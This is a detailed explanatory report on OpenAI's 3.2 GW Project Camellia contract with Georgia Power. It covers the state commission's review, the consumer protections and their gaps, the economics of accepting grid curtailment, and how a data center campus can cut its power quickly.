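Georgia's elected utility commissioners never voted on the OpenAI contract. Their staff reviewed it for six weeks, got some commitments from Georgia Power and chose not to object, which counts as approval under the state's rules. Georgia Power can enforce the contract against OpenAI, and the commissioners can hold Georgia Power to its commitments when they set rates. Residents of Effingham County don't yet have a clear way to enforce what OpenAI has promised them.

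### The rules for very large customers

In December 2024, Georgia Power asked the Georgia Public Service Commission to let it set special terms for its largest new customers. The utility expected unprecedented growth in demand and wanted to protect other customers in case large projects never materialized. The commissioners agreed unanimously in January 2025.

The Georgia Public Service Commission's *Order Approving Revisions to Georgia Power Company's Rules and Regulations* (2025) applies to new customers with at least 100 MW of demand. Georgia Power can require minimum bills and longer contracts from these customers, and it must use these terms to protect existing customers from the cost of adding them. Contracts could now run for 15 years instead of five, according to the commission's *PSC Approves Rule to Allow New Power Usage Terms for Data Centers* (2025). OpenAI's agreement runs for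 25 years.

Under the January order, Georgia Power only had to file each contract within 30 days after signing it, when it was too late for anyone to object. The commissioners fixed this in April with the Georgia Public Service Commission's *Order on Georgia Power Company's Revision to Rules and Regulations* (2025), which requires the company to file each contract at least 30 days before signing. If the commission's staff don't object within 30 days, the contract counts as approved. If the staff do object, the commissioners have another 30 days to act, and the contract goes ahead if they do nothing.

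According to the April order, the customer pays its normal charges or the minimum bill, whichever is higher, in each billing period. If the customer leaves early, it owes the minimum bill for every period left in the contract.

Suppose a customer has a minimum bill of $100 million a month. If its normal charges are $120 million, it pays $120 million. If it shuts down half its computers and its normal charges fall to $70 million, it still pays $100 million. If it leaves with ten years remaining, it owes $12 billion.

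The commissioners can raise the normal rates later, but they can't change the minimum bill in a signed contract. If new power plants cost more than Georgia Power expected, a customer that stays might cover the extra cost through higher normal rates, but one that leaves owes only the original minimum.

In April 2025, staff were concerned that Georgia Power had shown them a framework for setting minimum bills but no calculation they could reproduce. They found the framework reasonable in concept but kept the right to object to the actual amounts. Georgia Power must now update the inputs at least once a year and give staff the updated cost model.

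Alabama, where Georgia Power has a sister company, is considering a slower process. The Alabama Public Service Commission's *Generic Proceeding to Establish a Process for Consideration of Contracts* (2026) includes a proposal to allow 60 days for review and notify the state's attorney general of each contract. Approval would still be automatic if the commissioners did nothing.

### How the review went

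Georgia Power filed the OpenAI contract on 15 July 2026, a week before the two companies announced the campus. All 100 pages of the public copy were completely redacted, as Mark Woodall of the Sierra Club's Georgia chapter pointed out to the commissioners.

Staff had until 14 August to object to the contract. At a public meeting on 13 August, Tom Bond, the commission's director of utilities, said they would object unless Georgia Power agreed to certain changes. It would have been the first objection under the new rules, according to Kann (2026), in *Georgia Power deal to serve $20B OpenAI data center*.

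The commission's two Democrats wanted the commissioners to take a position themselves. Peter Hubbard said he wasn't comfortable leaving the review to staff, and Alicia Johnson, whose district includes Effingham County, agreed. The Current GA (2026) reported that Georgia Power agreed later that day to treat the contract as if filed on 27 July, which moved the deadline to 26 August.

Hubbard's strongest argument was that the contract was far larger than what commissioners typically approve in an integrated resource plan, the utility's long-term plan for meeting demand (The Current GA, *PSC deadline arrives for Georgia Power's 3.2 gigawatt OpenAI data center contract*, 2026). Unlike those plans, the OpenAI contract did not go through a contested public proceeding, where outside groups can study confidential information if they sign a nondisclosure agreement.

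Patty Durand, a consumer advocate and critic of the commission, complained that the new deadline fell one day before the commissioners' next energy committee meeting. But an objection on 26 August would have given the commissioners another 30 days. The deadline kept them out of the decision only because staff and Georgia Power reached a deal.

They filed a joint statement about an hour before the deadline. In it, staff said they did not object, and the contract counted as approved that day. On 27 August, Georgia Power filed the signed contract, which is for 3,210 MW. Haswell, the company's director of regulatory affairs, cited a nondisclosure agreement and competitive information as reasons to keep the entire contract secret (Haswell, 2026). The contract was the seventh to go through the process.

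Staff's threat to object clearly gave them some bargaining power, since Georgia Power made new commitments in the statement. But OpenAI did not sign the statement, which lists no changes to the contract.

### What Georgia Power agreed to

Some of the commitments, which the Georgia Public Service Commission (2026) published in its docket, give regulators and the public more information:

- If a large customer gives notice that it is ending its contract early, Georgia Power will tell the commission within 15 days.
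- Twice a year, it will publish a report on the performance and operations of its large data center customers.
- It will publish a summary of each new contract when it files it for review. For the OpenAI contract, it had 10 days to do so.

Georgia Power also promised that, if it signs enough contracts, revenue from large customers would keep typical household bills at least $15 a month lower from 2029 to 2031 than they would otherwise be.

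The main financial protection is that Georgia Power will not ask customers below 100 MW to cover the shortfall if a large data center ends its contract early. Bond explained at a meeting the next day that staff wanted to know whether they had the tools to protect customers if one data center or a group of them left, according to The Current GA's *PSC boosts safeguards in Georgia Power's massive contract with OpenAI* (2026).

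How much protection this gives depends on how the two sides defined the shortfall. They start with the forecast cost of serving all large data centers over their initial contract terms, then subtract the revenue from those data centers, exit payments, any savings from selling the unused capacity to someone else or avoiding new plants, and net benefits from the data centers as a group.

The exit payments include money "collected by or owed to" Georgia Power. Read literally, this means that if a departing customer owed $5 billion, for example, that debt would reduce the shortfall even if the customer never paid it.

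| | Customer pays all $5 billion | Customer pays $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast cost of serving all data centers | $60 billion | $60 billion |
| Revenue from all data centers, before exit payments | $52 billion | $52 billion |
| Shortfall before deductions | $8 billion | $8 billion |
| Exit payments collected or owed | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Savings from reselling capacity and avoiding new plants | $2 billion | $2 billion |
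| Shortfall covered by Georgia Power's promise | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Unpaid debt outside the promise | none | $4 billion |

Staff may not have intended this, and future commissioners could refuse to let Georgia Power collect the $4 billion from households. But it's strange to leave unclear what happens when a customer goes bankrupt, because that's what people worry about if the AI boom ends badly.

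The definition also uses forecast costs, so if a plant goes over budget, the extra cost isn't part of the shortfall. It covers only each contract's initial term, although the plants may take longer to pay off. Georgia Power did not promise that its shareholders would absorb any remaining shortfall. The commissioners will decide whether and how the company recovers it, including from other large customers.

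Liz Coyle, who runs the consumer group Georgia Watch, told Kann and Swartz that the letter was "full of 'ifs'" that could let costs shift to other customers later. Staff wrote that the terms were sufficient to protect existing customers. They have seen the contract and Coyle hasn't, but her reading is fair because the gaps are in the public statement.

### What the critics wanted

Before the original deadline, NRDC (2026), the Sierra Club's Georgia chapter and the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy wrote to the commission asking staff to object. Their letter gives specific terms, many taken from other states.

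| Issue | What the groups asked for | What is public about the Georgia contract |
|---|---|---|
| Length | At least 20 years | 25 years |
| Minimum bill | Based on at least 80% of the contracted capacity, and possibly 90% | The rules require one that covers new generation and transmission; the amount is secret |
| Exit fee | Minimum charges for every month left in the contract | The rules follow the same principle; the amount is secret |
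| Collateral | Cash or a bank's irrevocable letter of credit | The companies mention "financial assurances"; the form and amount are secret |
| Reducing the contracted capacity | The customer pays for any reduction | Nothing |
| Approval | A commission vote on contracts above a threshold, such as 500 MW or $1 billion | No vote |

The contract already met the groups' demand on length. Their concern about old equipment is still valid, because utilities often spread the cost of power plants and lines over 30 years or more. John Wilson, their expert witness in an earlier case, warned that future customers could have to pay the remaining costs if a large customer didn't renew and no other customer took its place.

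Collateral probably matters most, because an exit fee is worth only what the departing customer can pay. In Virginia, the utility Dominion requires $1.5 million in collateral per megawatt, with a discount of up to 70% for customers with good credit. Under the same rule, OpenAI's 3,210 MW would require about $4.8 billion, or $1.4 billion with the full discount. Michigan's default collateral requirement for the utility Consumers Energy is half the minimum charges left in the contract. For the hypothetical customer with a $100 million monthly minimum and 25 years remaining, that would be $15 billion.

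The groups also pointed to Louisiana, where Meta won approval for three new gas plants to serve a data center, partly by guaranteeing that other customers wouldn't pay for them. On the same day, Meta sold 80% of its ownership in a data center to a financing company, in a deal that would let Meta leave in as little as four years, according to the letter. Project Camellia's financing was still unsettled in July, so it matters which company has to pay if the project fails.

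Georgia Power and OpenAI answered the critics mostly with general assurances. A Georgia Power spokeswoman told Kann that the company was confident the contract had "strong financial safeguards". OpenAI repeated its promise to pay the project's costs. Neither company said in its reply how much collateral OpenAI has posted.

The case for keeping every page secret is weak. A week after filing the redacted contract, Georgia Power announced some of its main terms, including its length. The company has a better reason to hide prices, since it's negotiating with other data centers, but utilities elsewhere publish standard collateral, exit fees and minimum bills for all large customers and still attract data centers. NRDC and its partners asked Georgia to do the same.

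Criticism softened after the joint statement but did not stop. Winckler quotes Maggie Shober of the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy asking how Georgia Power calculates the cost of serving data centers. She also asked what happens if a data center needs less power and the utility can't find another buyer. The minimum bill is supposed to cover that case, but whether it does depends on how Georgia Power calculates the cost, which only staff and the companies can check.

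In mid-September, the commission met in Savannah, its first administrative meeting outside Atlanta in nearly 20 years. It then held a two-hour town hall, where residents pressed for stricter rules on data centers, according to Bryan County News' *Residents question OpenAI, Georgia Power at PSC meeting* (2026). Georgia Power's representatives answered some questions at the end. OpenAI's representatives attended but did not speak, and no Effingham County officials came. The residents were too late to influence the contract, which had been in force for more than two weeks.

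### Who could enforce each promise

Only Georgia Power and OpenAI are known to be parties to the contract, so Georgia Power would have to enforce OpenAI's promise to cut its power use. During an emergency it would have a strong reason to do so, because it would otherwise be short of power. Afterward, it might be tempted to waive a penalty for its largest customer, and the public might not find out. The twice-yearly reports will include an "operational update" on data centers, but Georgia Power hasn't committed to reporting whether each one made the cuts it was asked for.

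The commission's power over OpenAI is indirect. It regulates Georgia Power but doesn't approve the construction, location or operation of data centers (Georgia Public Service Commission, 2026). If Project Camellia failed to cut its power use, the commissioners could question Georgia Power and refuse to count on the full 1,000 MW when they review the utility's next plan.

Georgia Power can sue OpenAI or draw on its collateral if OpenAI doesn't pay. When the commissioners next set rates, they will decide whether other customers cover any shortfall. They could refuse to pass on the cost even without the joint statement, but the statement would make it much harder for Georgia Power to argue for a charge it had promised not to request.

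OpenAI overstated this protection when it announced the campus, saying that under the commission's rules, the project's costs "cannot be passed on to existing ratepayers". The rules require Georgia Power to use its discretion in a way designed to protect those customers, but don't guarantee that it will succeed. Wilson pointed out that Georgia Power signs these contracts before anyone outside the company can examine its next cost-of-service study, which shows how much it costs to serve each group of customers. If the guaranteed revenue is too low, either Georgia Power or its other customers will have to pay the difference.

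OpenAI promised a yearly public audit, which could embarrass the company but couldn't force it to do anything. In July, OpenAI didn't say who would choose the audit firm, whether the auditors would see the power contract, or what would happen if they found a broken promise.

Some commitments will also be easier to audit than others. Anyone with access to the accounts can check whether OpenAI has paid the $80 million in community benefits it promised over the life of the project. To check whether the project has raised residents' electricity rates, the auditors would have to estimate what rates would have been without it.

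OpenAI has said the Georgia Community Compact will include "clear accountability measures", but its strength will depend on who signs it. If the county signs it as a contract with penalties, the county could sue OpenAI for breaking it. If OpenAI simply publishes it, residents could complain but probably couldn't do much else. The county has the most bargaining power now, before it approves the detailed development plan, so this is the best time for residents to ask for penalties in the compact.

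### What the new majority can change

Democrats will hold three of the commission's five seats from January 2027, giving them control for the first time in decades. Democrats Hubbard and Johnson defeated two Republican incumbents in 2025, after the commission approved six rate increases in three years. On 3 November 2026, Hubbard won a full six-year term and Shelia Edwards won a Republican-held seat. Outside groups spent more than $5 million on the two 2026 races, including more than $3 million that pro-industry groups spent supporting Edwards' opponent, according to *Georgia Democrats take PSC majority, setting up power bill fights* (Swartz, 2026).

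In August, Hubbard said that customers needed both a guarantee and a way to enforce it, which would take three votes. Georgia Conservation Voters, a group that campaigned for the Democrats, said the deal might be at "the cutting edge of data center regulation", but only if a majority of commissioners was willing to enforce it.

The new majority probably won't try to cancel the OpenAI contract. Canceling it would take the votes of all three Democrats, and Johnson supported the August agreement, saying it gave residents and small businesses meaningful protection. The April 2025 order also prevents the commission from changing the minimum bill in a signed contract. After the election, Hubbard emphasized making better decisions in the future and said the commission should ensure data centers fully cover the extra costs they cause, according to 95.5 WSB's *New Democratic majority on Georgia PSC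 could bring changes to utility bills* (2026).

The commissioners can still raise the normal rates that OpenAI pays, because the order requires large customers to accept higher rates. They can also change how Georgia Power calculates minimum bills for future contracts, or require a commission vote on large contracts. The vote requirement seems the most likely early change, since Hubbard and Johnson both wanted a role in the OpenAI review. The order calls for Georgia Power and staff to discuss changes to the process after 12 contracts, but the commission kept the power to act sooner.

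Hubbard also wants to start an "affordability docket", a series of hearings on why power bills are high and how to reduce them, according to Fortune's *Democrats just won control of Georgia Power's regulator for the first time* (2026). The hearings could produce more information about the cost of serving data centers, though the commission would still have to decide how much to make public.

The first major test will be the rate case that Georgia Power must file by 1 July 2028. Base rates are frozen until the end of that year. Project Camellia will have used power for a few months at most by then, so the commissioners will have to rely mainly on forecasts of its revenue. If OpenAI leaves early, it will probably do so after that case, and the contract could run into the 2050s. Georgia voters haven't yet elected most of the commissioners who might have to enforce these promises.

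The new majority may have less time to reconsider the power plants Georgia Power is building for data centers. In its spring newsletter, the commission said it could still change or reverse its approval if Georgia Power didn't sign enough customers to use the plants. But Georgia Power expected to have contracts for all the new capacity by the end of 2026, just before the Democrats take control.

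## Why would an AI company agree to have its power cut?

An AI company loses money whenever its computers sit idle, so it needs a good reason to let a utility interrupt them. The main reason is that a company that accepts occasional cuts may get power for its campus years sooner than one that insists on full power in every hour. A few dozen idle hours a year cost far less than a long wait. Companies also need governments to let them build, and many voters have turned against data centers.

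### Connecting before the grid is ready

Building a data center takes 18 to 24 months, but connecting it to the US grid takes three to seven years, according to *Flexible Data Centers* (Brancucci, Cutler and colleagues, 2025). A company could easily finish a data center before the grid can power it. Connections can now take more than five years in the US and Europe, according to *Multiscale Grid Intelligence to Fight AI Data Centre Grid Defection* (Morstyn, Zhou and Whitfield).

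Much of the wait is for upgrades that the grid needs only in its most strained hours, so a utility may be able to connect a customer that agrees to use less power in those hours before the upgrades are finished.

Brancucci and colleagues modeled this for 500 MW data centers at six candidate sites, all served by one utility in PJM. Four of the sites had too little transmission capacity, and all six needed new generation because PJM has no spare capacity. Each data center would get firm service for part of its load. For the rest, it would rely on batteries, generators or reduced computing whenever the grid ran short, which would happen for 40 to 70 hours a year and sometimes last up to 16 hours at a time.

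On these terms, the data centers could reach full operation in about two years, three to five years sooner than with an ordinary connection. The researchers assumed two years to build the data center and a standard connection, about five years to add generation, and five to seven years for major transmission upgrades. The gain depends heavily on these assumptions because it is roughly the difference between them. Google paid for the study and reviewed it before publication, while it was asking FERC to connect flexible customers faster.

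The data centers in the study also pay for new capacity to cover their firm load, so accepting cuts alone would not bring the full gain. Uptime Institute's *Is demand response a viable accelerator for grid interconnects?* (2026) warns that the number of sites that can benefit depends on the region, the layout of the local grid and the size of the project. In Latitude Media's *A Google-backed blueprint for FERC’s data center fast lane*, Julia Hoos of Aurora Energy Research said that connecting or disconnecting a very large customer can redirect power across all of PJM, so it may require upgrades far from the site, which a study of individual sites would miss.

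OpenAI has said openly that it wants faster grid connections. In December 2025, a month before its Stargate Community plan, OpenAI (2025) urged FERC to improve the "speed, predictability, and scalability" of connections for large customers. It told the commission that it hoped to use a "Grid Flexibility Initiative" where possible. It also warned that slow connections could cause the United States to lose its advantage over China, which had added 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024.

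The November 2026 announcement was mostly about families who need heating and air conditioning. OpenAI may sincerely want both to help them and to connect its data centers faster, but it was already offering flexibility in its power use when it asked federal regulators for faster connections. In *OpenAI introduces program to reduce AI data center energy demand*, Tom's Hardware also interpreted the program as a way to get campuses online sooner.

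It's unclear whether this worked in Georgia. Georgia Power signed the contract in August 2026 and plans to deliver the first power in 2028, which is fast by national standards. But the utility is also building many new plants, and it might have offered OpenAI the same dates for firm service.

### Getting permission to build

On 3 November 2026, the day after OpenAI launched the program, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data center construction, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of the 41 votes (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026), winning only in Harwood, North Dakota.

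Mahoney (2026) reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that voters were angry about utility costs and pollution. Betz (2026) added land use and local control as concerns in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*.

These votes probably overstate how hostile the country is, because opponents are most likely to organize a ballot measure where a project has already caused a fight. But seven in 10 Americans oppose having an AI data center near them, according to *‘Clearly, people hate data centers’* (Osmonbekov, 2026), whose title quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

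State politicians are responding. In July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed an executive order aimed at stopping large tech companies from building new data centers for a year. In Texas, where OpenAI has several sites, Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa campaigned for a moratorium until the legislature could meet to pass restrictions, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). Senator-elect James Talarico wants to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centers, which one research group projects will cost nearly $3.3 billion.

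When OpenAI announced Project Camellia, its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that companies would get approvals only "if you're actually doing right by these communities", according to Axios' *OpenAI plans 3.2-gigawatt data center in Georgia*. He added that the communities had become much more sophisticated. His colleague John McCarrick cited community feedback as one reason for the Grid Protectors Program.

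The companies signed the Georgia contract in August, before the election, so the vote can't explain it. But the election may explain the timing of OpenAI's next steps. Two days after the vote, OpenAI introduced its National Community Compact and promised to stop using broad nondisclosure agreements with local officials. Gioino (2026), in *The midterms didn’t stop the AI buildout. They simply repriced it*, sees these promises as some of the additional concessions companies must now make to build data centers.

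Accepting power cuts addresses only some of voters' objections. It could make blackouts less likely and may reduce the need for new power plants, which could help hold down bills. It does nothing about land, water or noise, and it could make air pollution worse if a campus switches to diesel generators. In Effingham County, local benefits probably matter more. The county estimates that taxes from the campus will cut the average homeowner's property tax by 40%.

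In October, OpenAI also joined the investment firms Blackstone and SoftBank in forming the American Infrastructure Alliance, a lobbying group whose first task is to stop states from blocking AI data centers, according to Cawley (2026), in *OpenAI, Blackstone, Softbank form US data center lobbying group*.

### What idle computers cost

Suppose a 1 GW data center costs $40 billion, including its chips, and the owner writes that off evenly over five years. The write-off is $8 billion a year, or about $0.9 million an hour. At that rate, shutting down the whole data center for 50 hours would cost about $46 million, and opening a month late would cost about $670 million.

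This is a rough measure of the loss, because the owner pays for the chips whether or not they run. Lost revenue is a better one. Brancucci and colleagues put the yearly revenue of an AI data center at $4 million to $12 million per megawatt, based on industry figures and interviews with operators. They use $8 million as the median, which happens to give the same $8 billion a year for 1 GW.

The table shows how the cost changes with the hours cut and the revenue lost. Fifty hours is within the range those researchers found for their sites, and Uptime Institute gives a range of 100 to 400 hours for flexible connections.

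| Loss for a 1 GW data center | $4 million per MW a year | $8 million per MW a year | $12 million per MW a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 hours of cuts | $23 million | $46 million | $68 million |
| 100 hours of cuts | $46 million | $91 million | $137 million |
| 400 hours of cuts | $183 million | $365 million | $548 million |
| One month of delay, lost revenue | $333 million | $667 million | $1 billion |
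| One month of delay, lost revenue minus operating costs | $150 million | $300 million | $450 million |

The last row gives the fairest comparison. Until a data center opens, the company avoids most of the operating costs, which Brancucci and colleagues assume take 55% of revenue. During a short power cut, the company still pays its staff and saves little except electricity. In their model, energy costs $329 million a year per gigawatt, about 4% of the median revenue.

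By this measure, a month of delay costs as much as about 330 hours of cuts. This ratio doesn't depend on how valuable the computing is, because a higher value raises both costs by the same proportion.

But a delay happens once, while power cuts could recur throughout OpenAI's 25-year agreement with Georgia Power. If OpenAI lost 50 hours a year at the median revenue, the total loss would be worth about $490 million today, using the study's discount rate of 8% a year. That equals less than two months of delay. At 400 hours a year, the loss would be $3.9 billion, or about 13 months of delay. OpenAI could accept even 400 hours of cuts a year if they let it connect three years sooner, but not if they saved only six months.

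These figures assume that accepting cuts to 1 GW speeds up only that gigawatt. If accepting those cuts brought forward the whole 3.2 GW campus, OpenAI could accept about three times as many hours of cuts and still break even.

The profit margin is the weakest input. It is based on Equinix and Iron Mountain, which mainly rent out data center space, and an AI company's margin could be very different. If operating costs were 80% of revenue, a month of delay would cost only as much as about 146 hours of cuts. But a company that had already bought its chips would lose more from a delay, because the chips would become outdated while they sat without power.

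Brancucci and colleagues found that flexibility pays off only if it gets a data center connected at least two years sooner. Their threshold is higher because their data centers keep computing through most cuts. Each site spends an extra $1.2 billion to $1.4 billion over its life on batteries, generators and more expensive capacity. Connecting three years early earns each site an extra $2.3 billion to $3.2 billion, and connecting five years early earns an extra $4.7 billion to $5.5 billion.

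The two-year threshold doesn't apply directly to Project Camellia, because Georgia Power will supply the capacity there and charge for it. But it shows that whether agreeing to cuts makes financial sense depends heavily on what a company does during them. Buying enough equipment to avoid ever pausing its computers can cost much more than pausing them for 50 hours a year.

### Why the industry wanted 99.999% availability

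For years, many data center operators would have rejected this trade. Their standard was 99.999% availability, known as "five nines." Customers were willing to pay for that reliability because services such as payment systems and hospital records can fail as soon as the computers behind them stop. To provide it, operators installed batteries, backup generators, and duplicate power and cooling equipment.

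A computer that shuts down for 50 hours a year is available 99.4% of the time. The five-nines standard, which requires 99.999% availability, would allow 50 hours of downtime over more than 500 years.

But an operator can accept a cut in grid power and still meet the standard, because customers care about whether the service works. The operator can run on its own generators or move the work to another site. Some AI work, particularly training, can also wait.

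McCarrick, who says the industry has stopped defending "five nines" (99.999% availability), told Geman that improving technology was another reason for the program. Better technology lets an operator choose which jobs to slow down instead of treating every job as urgent.

The shortage of grid connections is probably just as important. When utilities could connect a data center quickly, an operator gave up almost nothing by demanding firm power, but now that demand may mean waiting years. Teneo's *How Data Centers are Remaking the U.S Electricity Sector* (2025) recommends that utilities and developers weigh the expected cost of an outage against the cost of delay, and write contracts that protect only the most critical work. *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* (Trabish, 2026) reports that by June 2026 companies were ready to negotiate on this basis but still lacked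 common operating guidelines.

McCarrick still exaggerates when he says nobody defends the old standard. PJM suggested connecting data centers faster as "non-capacity-backed load", for which the grid would not secure capacity. Data center companies were among those who objected, according to Teneo. They may be willing to negotiate cuts for one campus but still oppose a general rule that would cut their power first.

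### Why a company might still resist

PJM's independent market monitor doubts that data centers will cut their power voluntarily. According to Latitude Media, the monitor reasons that their computing earns far more than any likely payment or penalty. At the median revenue above, computing earns about $913 for each megawatt-hour of capacity, while the energy costs less than $50, so the price of electricity would have to rise enormously before an operator chose to stop.

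Brancucci and colleagues reply that a data center's real choice is between earning revenue with occasional cuts and earning none while it waits for a grid connection. This explains why a company would sign an agreement. It doesn't explain why the company would comply once the campus is running, because by then it has already gained the extra years of operation and each cut only costs it money.

A four-hour cut of 1,000 MW would cost OpenAI about $3.7 million at the median revenue and $5.5 million at the top of the range. This suggests that the penalty for not making the cut would have to exceed those amounts.

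A large enough payment could also persuade a company to agree. In the researchers' model of PJM in 2030, capacity is so scarce that it costs $1,116 per megawatt per day, or about $407 million a year for 1 GW. A company that could avoid that bill by losing $46 million of computing would save money. But the modeled price is above PJM's current cap, and Georgia Power doesn't buy its capacity through PJM's auctions.

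Power cuts hurt a company more when it is short of computing capacity. A company with spare computers can catch up on delayed work after a cut, but one whose computers are all busy can't make up the lost hours. The same shortage also makes opening a data center late more expensive, so a company may be eager to accept cuts before it connects and equally eager to avoid them afterward.

Some companies will try to avoid the choice by generating their own power, which Morstyn and colleagues call "grid defection". On-site plants can get a campus running without a full grid connection, but they also take time to build and have to keep working when a generator fails.

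Customer contracts helped keep data centers out of demand response in the past, and they are still an obstacle. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Curtailable Connection* (2026) notes that strict availability guarantees may stop large customers from accepting cuts that are technically possible.

At a campus where it runs its own models, OpenAI has more freedom to cut power than a company that rents space or computers to others. It could pause training and keep answering users, or send their requests to another campus. Sending requests elsewhere works only if the other campus has spare computers and isn't facing a cut of its own. A heat wave or winter storm can strain the grid across several states, so if OpenAI signs similar agreements elsewhere, it may have to reduce power at several campuses at once.

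## How can a campus cut its power within about a minute?

OpenAI hasn't promised to cut power within a minute, or given any other response time. It said in the announcement, which Geman quotes, that it would agree with utilities on "how quickly" each campus can reduce demand. Any deadline in the Georgia contract is still secret.

In a trial at a London data center in December 2025, a cluster of 96 AI chips received a surprise instruction to use 40% less power and did so in roughly a minute, according to *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (2026) by Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius. EPRI is a research institute for the power industry, National Grid owns transmission lines in Britain, and Nebius runs the data center. In another test, the cluster cut its power use by 30% within 40 seconds, though NVIDIA, which made the chips, reports 30 seconds.

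Project Camellia's maximum cut is 31%, about the same proportion as the London cluster's 30% cut. But the London cluster drew only 130 kW, so a 1,000 MW cut would be more than 25,000 times the size of the cluster's cut.

Georgia Power may not need such a fast response. If the utility has forecast a peak, a campus could take an hour to reduce its demand. US grid operators generally have 15 minutes to rebalance supply and demand after a large power plant fails.

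Cutting power within a minute matters more on a small grid. In August 2019, Britain lost 1.38 GW of generation within seconds. Frequency fell from its normal 50 cycles a second to 48.8 in a little over a minute, and automatic equipment then disconnected about 1.1 million customers. The 40-second test in London imitated this event. Georgia belongs to a much larger grid covering most of eastern North America, so the same loss there would lower the frequency far less.

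### What happens during a curtailment

The utility first sends the campus an instruction. In London, this specified the notice period, the new power level, how long to stay there, and how quickly to ramp down and back up. Georgia Power might tell Project Camellia to start in 30 minutes, reach 2,200 MW within 10 minutes, stay there for four hours and return to full power over an hour.

Software at the campus, called a controller, receives the instruction. It has to check that the message is genuine, because a hacker who could forge one could switch off 1,000 MW. It then compares the target with the campus's current power use and gives each building a power budget.

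Next, the controller chooses which computing jobs to slow or stop. Operators need to rank the jobs in advance, since nobody has time to ask each team what can wait. They also have to treat a large training run as a single job. Its chips work in step, so slowing 1% of them by 15% would slow the entire run by nearly 15% while saving almost no power.

The controller then sends the new limits to the servers. In Effingham Herald's *AI Data Centers*, Georgia Tech's Akanksha Menon told residents that one AI chip needs roughly a kilowatt, so a campus this size would probably have well over a million chips. Some servers will miss the command or respond late. If equipment responsible for 2% of a 1,000 MW cut failed to respond, the campus would fall 20 MW short, so the controller should aim for a slightly larger cut than the utility requested.

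Finally, the controller measures the result and corrects it. Sensors in the chips report their power use every few seconds, but they don't cover the other processors, the network or the storage. Meters on the server racks cover all the equipment, but in London they reported only every 20 seconds or every minute. Readings taken once a minute are too infrequent for the controller to correct a mistake before a one-minute deadline. Emerald AI's software therefore estimated total power from the chip sensors, and the company's engineers checked the estimates against the rack meters afterward.

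The utility will care most about the power reading at the meter where the campus connects to the grid. That reading includes cooling and losses in the campus's own electrical equipment, so a controller could meet its target for the servers and still miss the target in the contract.

Software can do almost all of this in seconds. If the utility has to phone a control room and wait for a manager's approval, a one-minute deadline will pass before any chip slows down.

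### The main ways to cut power

The values in this table are rough estimates for a highly automated campus.

| Method | Time to take effect | Possible cut | How long it can last | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the chips' power limits | Seconds | Around 10% to 30% of the chips' power | Indefinitely | Slower computing |
| Pause training | Seconds, or minutes if it must save first | Most of the paused servers' power | Hours or longer | A later finish |
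| Delay batch work | Seconds to minutes | Most of the paused servers' power | Until the results are due | Late results |
| Send user requests elsewhere | Seconds for new requests, minutes for long ones | Depends on spare computers elsewhere | As long as they stay spare | Spare computers and repeated work |
| Ease cooling | Minutes | A few percent of campus power | Minutes to hours | Hotter equipment |
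| Batteries | Less than a second | Up to their rated power | Usually 2 to 4 hours | Equipment and less backup |
| Generators | Ten seconds to several minutes | Up to their rated power | As long as fuel and permits allow | Fuel, pollution and noise |

**Lowering power limits.** Most of a chip's power use is roughly proportional to its clock speed multiplied by the square of its voltage. A chip can run at a lower voltage when its clock is slower, so its power use falls faster than its speed. If an operator lowers the clock speed by 15% and the voltage by 10%, this part of the power use falls by about 31% (0.85 × 0.9² ≈ 0.69).

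Memory and other components save less, so the overall saving is smaller. It also gets worse with deeper cuts, because the voltage can't go below a certain minimum. Lowering the limits is still usually the best first step, since it works within seconds and every job keeps running.

**Pausing training.** A training run regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model and everything else the computers need to resume. Suppose a model has 1 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the checkpoint takes 14 bytes for each, or 14 terabytes. Storage that writes a terabyte a second would save it in 14 seconds, but storage a tenth as fast would take 140 seconds, too long for a one-minute deadline.

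The operator could also stop the run immediately and later restart it from the previous checkpoint. If the run saves every 30 minutes, this loses 15 minutes of work on average. If the power reduction will be brief, a better option is to leave the servers on and pause the chips with the model still in memory. The paused chips keep drawing some power. A blackout during the pause would erase any unsaved work, so the operator would still want to save a checkpoint soon after pausing.

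**Delaying batch work.** Some customers submit large sets of documents or questions and don't need the results until the next day. AI companies also run their own batch jobs, such as testing models or generating training data. These jobs are the easiest to stop because they consist of many small tasks, so the servers can finish the current ones and not start any more. Deadlines limit how long the work can be delayed. A customer promised results within 24 hours might accept a four-hour delay but not several in a row.

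**Sending requests elsewhere.** A company can redirect new user requests to another campus within seconds. The distance adds little delay, because a signal can travel 1,500 km through optical fiber and back in about 15 milliseconds, while the model often takes seconds to answer. The other campus needs spare computers with the right model already loaded. Requests in progress have to finish first or start again there, and an AI agent's task can run for many minutes.

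An operator can cut the power used for cooling by letting the cooling water or the building warm by a few degrees, but can't switch off the cooling to chips that are running hard, because they would overheat very quickly. Cooling might use a lot of electricity at Project Camellia. OpenAI says its closed-loop water system will use little water, and Menon pointed out that dry cooling and chillers, which can also save water, use more electricity than evaporative cooling.

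*Power Access for AI*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a 70 MW test site that cut its power quickly without interfering with the AI chips. Operators controlled auxiliary equipment and could disconnect the site from the grid and run it independently. This approach would appeal to an AI company because its computers keep working, but the site needs another source of power to replace what it stops taking from the grid.

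Batteries can replace grid power in less than a second, so the computers don't need to slow down. Most data centers already have batteries of this kind, with enough power to run for a few minutes while their generators start. According to the London trial's report, large batteries typically last 2 to 4 hours. That is long enough for many summer peaks but too short for a winter storm that strains the grid all day.

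Using backup batteries to reduce a campus's demand on the grid is risky because it drains them when the grid is most likely to fail. If a campus used three quarters of its stored energy to help the utility and a blackout followed, it would have only the last quarter to protect its equipment. An operator can avoid this by keeping part of the battery's charge in reserve, but then has to buy a larger battery.

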